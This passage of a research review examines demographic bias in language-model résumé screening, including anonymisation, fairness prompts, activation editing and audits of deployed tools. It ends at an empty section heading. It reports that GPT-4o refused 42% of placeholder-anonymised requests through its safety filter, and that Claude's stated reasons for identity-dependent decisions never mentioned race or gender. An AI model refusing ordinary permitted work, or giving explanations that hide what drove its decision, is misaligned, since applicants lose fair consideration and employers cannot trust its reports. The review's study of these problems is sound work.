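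This could explain why models that prefer women for a given job still steer them towards traditional work. It doesn't yet explain why the models suggest lower salaries to women, because none of these comparisons included base models' salary suggestions.

### Do models infer ability from group membership?

A simple formula for statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges a person partly by beliefs about a group's average, is:

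estimated ability = *w* × evidence + (1 − *w*) × believed group average

Here *w*, between 0 and 1, is how informative the employer thinks the evidence is. Suppose an employer believes that men average 60 and women 50, but gives credentials a weight of 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, perhaps because he thinks women have to overcome more to earn them. If both have credentials worth 80, he rates the man at 70 and the woman at 74. If neither has any credentials, he uses only the averages and rates the man at 60 and the woman at 50.

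Wang and colleagues found both parts of this pattern in post-trained models. An increase of one standard deviation in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds of selection for a white, non-disabled man, and 0.32 for an otherwise identical woman. The same increase also helped Black and disabled candidates more. When a résumé had no work history, which also hid the candidate's skills, the advantage of women fell from 0.136 to 0.096 and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from 0.072 to 0.121. Black candidates also did slightly worse, though that could be chance. Both parts of the pattern were weak or absent in base models.

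The theory fits these results only partly. Women without a work history lost some of their advantage but were still ahead of equivalent men, whereas the employer in the example would put them behind. The theory also explains the disability penalty poorly. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for a candidate with average qualifications, the two mechanisms together should have made post-training slightly favourable to disabled people. It was unfavourable overall because disability also carried a deduction that didn't depend on credentials, though their regression estimate of this deduction is imprecise. That is closer to taste-based discrimination, in which an employer marks a group down whatever the evidence shows.

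Even if the behaviour is statistical discrimination, it isn't necessarily rational. According to *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025), most economic work assumes that employers know the true distribution of skills, while more recent work stresses mistaken beliefs. Wang and colleagues leave open which assumption fits models in the real labour market. In their experiment, though, every résumé appeared under all eight identities, so identity gave no information about ability and using it could not improve a choice.

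### What Olmo-3's training data can explain

To find out why disabled candidates fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the 110,295 safety examples in Olmo-3's fine-tuning data. Similar shares mentioned gender (5.8%), race (5.1%) and disability (4.6%). But examples about how people in a group are perceived or treated were 22% rarer for disability than for gender and 33% rarer than for race. Examples that advocate equality were 34% and 40% rarer, respectively.

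In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, they also changed one label on a candidate, for instance from non-disabled to disabled, and measured how far this pushed the model's internal state towards selecting that person at each layer. At the final layer, post-training had increased the push from a "Black" label by 0.440 and from a "female" label by 0.267, and reduced the push from a "disabled" label by 0.083.

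The internal measurements confirm that post-training changed how the model processes these labels, but they don't show that the mix of safety examples caused the change, since the comparison covers only three groups and nobody retrained the model on a different mix. The order of the gains also doesn't quite fit that explanation. Examples about treatment and equality were more common for race than for gender, yet across the ten pairs women gained more from post-training than Black candidates did.

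Simple word counts explain even less. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female than male words in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, too few to account for the jump in female characters. When they labelled the gender attached to each mention of the 15 occupations, most occupations were predominantly male. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model several times, changing only the number of examples about each group, and run the hiring task on each version.

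### Prejudice that appears only through dialect

Post-training can also improve a model's statements about a group without changing its other associations. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which tested models released between 2019 and 2023. They gave the models tweets in African American English or standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race.

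All the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The occupations they linked most closely to the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, while those they linked least closely included psychologist, professor and economist.

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They asked the models directly about African Americans and looked at the adjectives each model associated with them most strongly. On a scale from −2 (most negative) to 2 (most positive), these adjectives averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The adjectives associated with African American English stayed strongly negative, at −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5. The two models also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of models that differ only in their feedback training. Few people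 write a résumé in dialect, but a system that reads chat messages or interview transcripts would encounter it.

Later work suggests that post-training can add to the problem. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers, to decide what behaviour to reinforce. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often scored texts in African American language below equivalent texts in mainstream white English. The training text is skewed too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the filters developers use to clean it remove a disproportionate amount of African American language.

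*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, the base model gave a biased answer 49.6% of the time and the post-trained model 8.1%. But when asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with such terms, where 50% would be neutral, the base model gave biased pairings 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%. Sun and colleagues found that the post-trained model tended to process the two words as colours, and suggested that its safeguards therefore did not activate.

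That result may reflect colour symbolism more than views of people. When Sun and colleagues instead used names typical of Black and white people, the biased share in the post-trained model was 38.5%, meaning it gave the negative term to the white name more often than to the Black name. This matches the hiring audits, in which names usually signal race clearly enough that models treat Black applicants at least as well as white ones.

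Dialect bias persists in language models. Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that it was worse when a model compared two texts directly, as it might with two applicants. Further training to treat dialects equally reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged one text at a time, but the gains were unreliable in comparisons. The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialects, so naming a group does not always lead a model to correct for bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the research to Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin and found covert bias in judgements about housing.

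### Why "models copy past discrimination" is too simple

Language models do not seem to simply copy employers' bias against Black applicants, even before later training could correct it. Wang and colleagues compared their results with a review of 169 field experiments, in which employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than white ones. The post-trained models they tested selected Black candidates 9% more often on average, and the base models also slightly favoured them. In the study by Bone and colleagues, only three of the ten base models put Black names at a measurable disadvantage. One likely reason is that training text contains much discussion of groups and jobs but few records of who got an interview.

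Copying from training text better explains job stereotypes and prejudice against dialects, which both have clear precedents in human writing and behaviour. But the text itself reflects reality poorly. OLMo's training text, for example, underrepresents women.

The opposite explanation, that training text introduces the prejudice and post-training removes it, fits Gemma 3 and Granite 4 on race. It doesn't fit age, where post-training usually made the prejudice worse, or dialect, where the prejudice remained. There is also little evidence that post-training caused the reversal in racial bias between GPT-3.5 and later models, since most recent base models show no preference for white applicants even before post-training. Neither study tested the base model behind GPT-3.5, which might have had that preference.

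## Does removing names or asking for fairness stop the bias?

Removing a candidate's name stops a model from reacting to the name, but other details in a résumé can still reveal gender and ethnicity. Asking a model to be fair is less reliable, because it works in simple tests but often fails in realistic ones. Both remedies are cheap for employers and don't require retraining the model.

### Hiding the name or telling the model to ignore it

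*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing names and asking for fairness in a Japanese setting. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 60 American résumés in the standard Japanese format, then made 24 versions of each, 12 with men's names and 12 with women's. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé.

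Hoffstedde and colleagues then told the models to disregard each candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name. The gap was still 0.14 points, and the small drop could easily be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B had shown no significant preference without the instruction but significantly favoured women with it, though the change was small. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

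Software that replaced each name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap, because it made the man's and woman's applications identical. This confirms that the software caught every name, but it doesn't show how well anonymisation works on real applications, where men's and women's résumés differ in other ways. The models still gave the two applications different scores in about 17% of pairs, which measures how much their scores vary by chance.

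GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because it triggered the model's safety filter. If an employer's software treated refusals as rejections, it would have turned away the applicants in those requests.

### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the clues to gender and ethnicity that remain after an employer removes names from résumés. They generated 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which were chosen to suggest a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). For example, a Malay candidate might volunteer at a mosque, and a man might build computers as a hobby.

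Models could easily tell which group each version was meant to suggest. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every member of a group and makes no false guesses. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the languages to identify ethnicity. Languages didn't help it identify gender, but its score rose to 0.77, 0.86 and then 0.98 as activities, volunteering and hobbies were added in turn. Several clues together are nearly as informative as a name, even though each is weak alone.

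Tan and colleagues then had 18 models compare each version with the original résumé, which had no such details. In a separate test, the models scored every version out of 100. Chinese men did best in both tests. Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. In the scoring test, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what most audits with names have found. One possible reason is that the "male" details, such as a robotics club, sounded more relevant to work than the "female" ones, such as baking.

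In the comparisons, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Picking the best and worst of eight groups exaggerates the gap, because chance alone would separate them somewhat. But the groups ranked in a similar order across models, which chance would not produce.

Asking the models for a short explanation before the verdict did not reduce the average gap, which rose to 7.2 points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the tests for an overall direction of change was significant.

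Tan and colleagues removed the other details first, so their test of Gemini does not show whether deleting the languages would have hidden ethnicity. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) therefore listed English as the only language on every résumé. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section on community work, activities and interests. This section suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background in one of three ways (explicitly, through community ties or subtly). With two texts for each combination and one version without markers, each résumé had 31 versions, for 620 in total.

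Nine freely downloadable models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with subtle clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. An employer that deletes the name, nationality and languages therefore still leaves many candidates' backgrounds identifiable.

Chen and Xiao also tested whether the models act on what they can identify, using 41,717 comparisons between pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose one candidate and the alternative was Anglo, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. Seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when ties were allowed, and the disparity disappeared.

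Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. When forced to choose, the models strongly favoured whichever candidate came first. They also chose résumés with the extra section more often than those without it, and most often when the section had no ethnic markers. The ties don't prove that ethnicity had no effect, since a forced choice can magnify a slight preference. But a ratio that depends on forbidding ties is poor evidence that a model would reject minority applicants in ordinary screening.

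In ordinary scoring, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The yes-or-no test revealed little because most models advanced every candidate.

These small differences seem to conflict with the rankings that Tan and colleagues found. The two studies used different countries, clues, models and measures. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group included a top-scoring résumé for a job, so a one-point lead counted as much as a 20-point lead. When scores are close, leftover clues may therefore determine which résumé comes first while changing the scores only slightly.

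Chatbots can also add clues about gender when they write résumés. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each under 40 different names. The researchers then removed the names and gendered word endings, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether each résumé was written for a man or a woman. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing.

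The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini preferred *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one neutral form, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The classifier barely distinguished German from Turkish names. Leininger and colleagues stress that finding a clue doesn't prove that any screening system would use it. Job seekers can avoid adding the clue by leaving their name out of the prompt and inserting the name afterwards.

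### When a proxy is also a qualification

Employers can't simply delete every proxy, because some are also evidence of skill. Suppose an applicant for the payroll job writes that she has kept her mosque's accounts for five years as a volunteer. That line reveals her religion and hints at her ethnicity, but it may also be her best evidence of bookkeeping. Deleting it would put her at a disadvantage to an applicant who learned bookkeeping in a paid job. Changing "mosque" to "community organisation" would remove the clue and keep the evidence. Reducing candidates to lists of standard skills takes the same idea further.

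The overlap also makes experiments harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a screener might reasonably value a robotics club as a sign of technical interest, but they note that the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In another test, where only the candidate's languages differed, the version suggesting a Chinese candidate won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs required a particular language. That is good evidence of a preference by ethnicity, but it doesn't show whether the gender differences came from stereotypes or from the apparent relevance of the hobbies.

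A college can be both a proxy for race or gender and a qualification. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) varied the names and colleges on real résumés from 40 occupations, using Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models rated each résumé's match to a job on a scale from 1 to 10. With Llama 3.1, names had no detectable effect, but the college affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% with Llama 3. Iso and colleagues conclude that recent models have mostly lost their bias about names but are still biased about education.

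Both parts of that conclusion need caution. The average effects of education were small. For Llama 3.1, the estimated differences between Ivy League graduates and graduates of women's or historically Black colleges averaged at most about 0.03 points on the 10-point scale, and the differences for historically Black colleges were zero or positive. GPT-4o's differences were 0.01 points or less. The list of men's names also includes Lucía, Juana and Joanna, and the list of women's names includes Benjamin and Rodrigo, so the test could easily miss a gender bias.

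Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, measured the possible downsides of deletion. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that represent text but don't chat, to build tools that score job candidates. The data were 24,000 synthetic profiles, and some versions of the tools were trained on scores deliberately lowered for women. Those versions learned the bias from the candidates' biographies, even though gender was not among the listed qualifications.

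Peña and colleagues then tried two ways of removing gender information during training. In the first, they found the words that most influenced the scores, such as "husband", "children" and "family", masked them along with the names, and retrained the tool. In the second, called adversarial training, they trained an extra network to predict each candidate's gender from the tool's internal representation, and trained the tool to make those predictions fail. The table shows shortlists of 500 from the BERT tools. The last three columns give the share of candidates deserving a place under the unbiased scores who made the shortlist.

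| Version of the tool | Women on shortlist | Deserving men found | Deserving women found | All deserving candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on unbiased scores | 51.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Trained on biased scores | 30.6% | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 45.8% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

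Masking words gave men and women nearly equal places but found fewer deserving candidates than adversarial training did, probably because the masked words carried some information about the job as well as about gender. Adversarial training kept more of that information but left a larger gap between men and women. Both methods found more deserving candidates than the biased tool, so removing bias did not reduce accuracy here. It is unclear whether either method would work as well on real hiring data, where nobody knows exactly what bias the scores contain.

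### Fairness instructions in more realistic tests

In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) gave three small models the past job activity of 300 users and asked for five suitable job titles. The prompt called each person either "this user" or something that hinted at gender or age, such as "her" or "a senior citizen". The researchers measured how much each list overlapped with the "this user" list, then took the difference between the groups with the most and least overlap. A difference of zero means every group's list is equally close to the neutral one.

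The study's headline result, an improvement in fairness of up to 74%, is for age in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and uses a related measure of spread. The results for gender were much worse. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference rose from 0.061 without any fairness instruction to between 0.167 and 0.180 with each of the three that Rotar and colleagues tried. Two of the instructions, one calling the model an "unbiased" recommender and the other asking it to reflect on possible biases, increased the difference in all three models. The third, which named gender explicitly, reduced the difference from 0.077 to 0.027 in Llama and from 0.106 to 0.080 in Mistral 7B.

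A model could get a perfect result on this measure and still steer women and men toward different jobs. If the neutral list contains a nursing job and an engineering job, the model could keep only the nursing job for women and only the engineering job for men, and both lists would overlap equally with the neutral one.

When the same models recommended news to a user the prompt called "her", the instruction that named gender sometimes led them to suggest a disproportionate number of stories about women, such as women's sports and achievements. Rotar and colleagues did not check the job recommendations for this effect, because job titles seldom contain gendered words.

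Instructions to avoid bias can also work in a simple prompt but fail when an employer adds ordinary details. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT résumés under different names and pronouns, with one of four such instructions. In a simple prompt, the models showed almost no racial or gender gap. The instructions stopped preventing bias when the researchers added Meta's name as the employer, job locations, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

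With the same instructions and the longer prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates, and the models also favoured women, generally by less. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so the models weren't simply following the company's stated values.

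Asking the commercial models for brief reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. An employer therefore can't assume a prompt that passed an audit will stay fair after a recruiter edits it.

Reading the model's reasons would not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", calling her military IT skills transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for "primarily government/military experience". Either explanation would seem reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

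### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Asking a model not to use its demographic associations doesn't remove them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that demographic details could shift an internal measure of a user's competence in small open models, even when the answers showed no difference. Artificially raising that measure increased the share of candidates that Gemma 2 2B would hire from 50% to 75%, so these hidden differences could affect hiring decisions.

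Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise such associations directly. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They fed each model invented texts associated with different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction along which activations vary with race or gender. They rescaled this direction to account for how much each number normally varies.

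When the model read a real application, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1), *v* · *u* is the activation's position along it, and *b* is the midpoint. If activations for texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and those for texts about Black people average 1, then *b* is 2, and the edit moves activations at 3.2 and 0.9 to 2. It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to the direction, which is meant to preserve what the model knows about the candidate's skills.

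Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for both race and gender, at every layer, in four open models. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and were always below 2.5. Without the edit, the models also favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced that preference, although the researchers had built it from texts that didn't involve these colleges. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and not just judging its prestige.

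The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. With the realistic prompt, it also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. This 13.5-point rise seems too large to mainly reflect the correction of bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Closing an 11-point racial gap by raising the lower group would add only 5.5 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 5.5. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, and the study did not test whether the edited model still chose the best candidates.

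*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which develops a related method, warns that erasing an attribute does not guarantee fairness. The attribute may be entangled with information needed for the task, and incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection. To make such an edit, an employer also needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually provide.

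### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Removing names has the strongest evidence, at least against bias caused by the name itself. It works for any model because the name is no longer in the input, but it leaves proxies for gender and race in place. Neutralising internal directions ranks second. It worked in several realistic settings and against one proxy, but the evidence comes from a single study of four open models. Removing gender information during training ranks third because Peña and colleagues tested it only on older models and synthetic profiles with a known bias.

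Fairness instructions rank lower, even though researchers have tested them more widely, because they often fail in the more realistic tests. Asking the model to explain its decisions ranks last because it has no consistent benefit and may make a biased decision look well reasoned.

A fair test of grounding would therefore also run the same model, without retrieved documents, on the same résumés with the names removed. If researchers test only résumés with names, they may find that retrieved documents reduce bias but not learn whether deleting the names would have reduced it as much.

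## What happens when employers use such systems?

Records from deployed hiring tools can show large disparities even when the tool never sees applicants' names. Such records are rare, and the best come from a tool that was not a language model. The main evidence on language models from real applicants is a comparison by a company that sells a rival product. A separate experiment tested how people respond to biased recommendations.

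### Four million applications to one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

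Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the employers' final decisions. They treat the other 42% as rejected because a position drew about 2,400 applications, and recruiters could not have read them all.

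These models scored game results rather than résumés. The study therefore shows what can happen when many employers share a screening tool, but it does not estimate how biased language models are.

Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar combined result. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested.

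| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Tested positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had passed at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Fewer than 1% of positions had adverse impact against Hispanic or white applicants.

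*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary from Stanford HAI, gives the figures as 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants, but those are percentages of applications, not applicants. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias", which the data can't show because nobody knows whom these employers would have chosen without the tools. Adverse impact also doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that a test serves a business need. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

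Missing data also limit the results. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, and Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They could test 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. They therefore expect their totals to be too low. The rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race do better or worse at the games than people who don't.

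The disparities arose even though the games contained no names, colleges or hobbies, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Outside researchers paid by pymetrics checked seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Apparently, a model that meets the standard on its training data can still fail it with real applicants.

### How pooling hides a disparity

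In this invented example, one vendor screens applicants for two employers, a parcel depot and an insurance company:

| Position | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel sorter | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 560 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Claims analyst | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 70 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both combined | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 630 (63%) | 1.09 |

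Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, yet Black applicants do better than white ones when the figures are combined. This happens because most Black applicants applied for the job with the higher pass rate, and most white applicants applied for the other. Combining figures can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions, as it did for gender in Kline and colleagues' field experiment.

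In the pymetrics data, even combining positions within a broad occupational group hid most of the adverse impact. For management jobs as a whole, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but about 15% of the individual management positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only group where the combined ratio fell below 0.8.

Testing positions separately produces false alarms when samples are small. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 10.6% to 17.6%, and some of the additional cases are probably due to chance. Separate tests are still useful, because a vendor's good average across other companies' jobs doesn't help someone applying for a particular job.

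### Rejected everywhere

When employers share a vendor, the same people may also be rejected repeatedly. The tool rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% (0.42⁴) and 0.02% (0.42¹⁰). Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce.

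Part of the reason is that pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them in later applications for up to 330 days. Also, 42 models served more than one company. But few people applied to two companies that used the same model, so most of the excess must have come from different models that treated the same game results similarly.

The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants are weaker than others, and even a perfect assessment would reject them more often than average wherever they applied, so their rejections would not look independent. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by 108 large companies did look independent. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were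 few weak candidates for every company to reject, whereas real applicants vary much more.

A simulation partly answers the objection. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the models assess 939 applicants, most of whom had actually applied to only one or two positions. Every applicant passed with at least 52 models, so by the tool's own standard everyone was suitable for some jobs. The simulation then limited people to jobs that had attracted some of the same applicants as the jobs they had applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

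Language models could also lead different employers to reject the same people, since Bommasani and colleagues note that tools from different companies can do this if they share training data or a base model. How much it happens would depend on what drives the decisions. Many of the name effects in the experiments changed when the researchers reran the model, so an applicant hurt by one at one employer might not be hurt at the next. But if a model consistently penalized career breaks, for example, an applicant who had taken one would be at a disadvantage with every employer that used it.

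### Nine language models and a vendor's own

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, compared nine language models with Match Score, a matching model made by Eightfold. All four authors work for the company, which has an interest in showing that its product beats general-purpose models.

The study's data are more realistic than those of most audits. They consist of about 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and the candidates had declared their race, gender or both. Software removed names and other personal details before any model received a résumé. The language models were also instructed not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected attributes. A candidate counted as selected if a model scored them at or above that model's median score.

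Anzenberg and colleagues measured accuracy by checking which candidates had gone on to an on-site interview, an offer or a job. Accuracy in the table is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5. The other columns give the selection-rate ratio for the worst-off group.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
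|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Eight of the nine language models fell below 0.8 for race, and all nine fell below it for race and gender combined. The name audits, however, mostly found small gaps, often in favour of Black candidates. The results are compatible because these candidates had different careers and the models never saw their names. Unequal selection rates here could come from real differences in experience, proxies left in the résumés, or both.

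The low ratios are also a poor guide to how Black and white candidates compare. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white ones, 65.9% of Black ones and 59.3% of Native American ones. Its ratio of 0.77 is the Native American rate divided by the Asian rate, and the margin of error (0.07) is wide enough to include 0.8. The Black rate divided by the white rate is 0.96. For Llama 4 Maverick it is 0.94, though that model selected only 46.7% of Hispanic candidates, compared with 66.2% of Asian ones.

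There are three reasons to discount Match Score's lead. First, it was trained on hiring data, while the language models were general-purpose and had only a prompt. Second, the candidates came from Eightfold's own audit data. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, the ratings helped produce the outcomes used to test them. Third, a median cut-off selects more than half of all candidates. An employer that interviews the top 5% might see quite different ratios, both for Match Score and for the language models.

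The comparison is still useful evidence that an employer can't assume selection rates will be equal just because it removed names and told the model to be fair. A group with no product to sell should repeat it on current models.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often reply that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that helps. The researchers gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Every valid answer therefore favoured either the white or the non-white candidates by two to one.

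Each participant did this four times, first without help and then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the bias of embedding models like those in Wilson and Caliskan's résumé study. The 16 occupations included high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and low-status ones such as housekeeper. The results come from 1,526 choices. Each cell of the table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates, followed by how often people did.

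| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI / people | Low-status jobs: AI / people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 49% | – / 41% |
| Balanced | 50% / 49% | 50% / 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% / 75% | 77% / 70% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% / 25% | 24% / 23% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% / 9% | 0% / 14% |

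People followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. The 90% figure is the chance that two of the three candidates someone picked were white. White candidates therefore filled about 63% of the places, up from half. But with two candidates in each group, about 95% of white candidates were selected and about 55% of the others, a ratio of 0.58.

The AI's recommendations influenced even participants who called them low quality. After extreme recommendations against white candidates, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before choosing. Wilson and colleagues report that this raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%, but no single comparison was statistically significant.

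The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow a model. Participants were paid to take part online, many had little hiring experience, and they faced no consequences for choosing badly. The four main candidates were also about equally good, so the recommendation was one of the few reasons to prefer any of them. Recruiters have better grounds to overrule a model when they can see that it has ranked a weak candidate first. The simulated bias was far stronger than the gaps of one or two percentage points in most name audits, and copying a model with gaps that small would bias recruiters' choices only slightly.

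Still, employers often have to choose between similar candidates, and the name experiments found that bias matters most in these close decisions. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that policies requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. Reviewers would have to notice a pattern across many decisions, and each participant saw only a few.

### Where Mobley v. Workday stands

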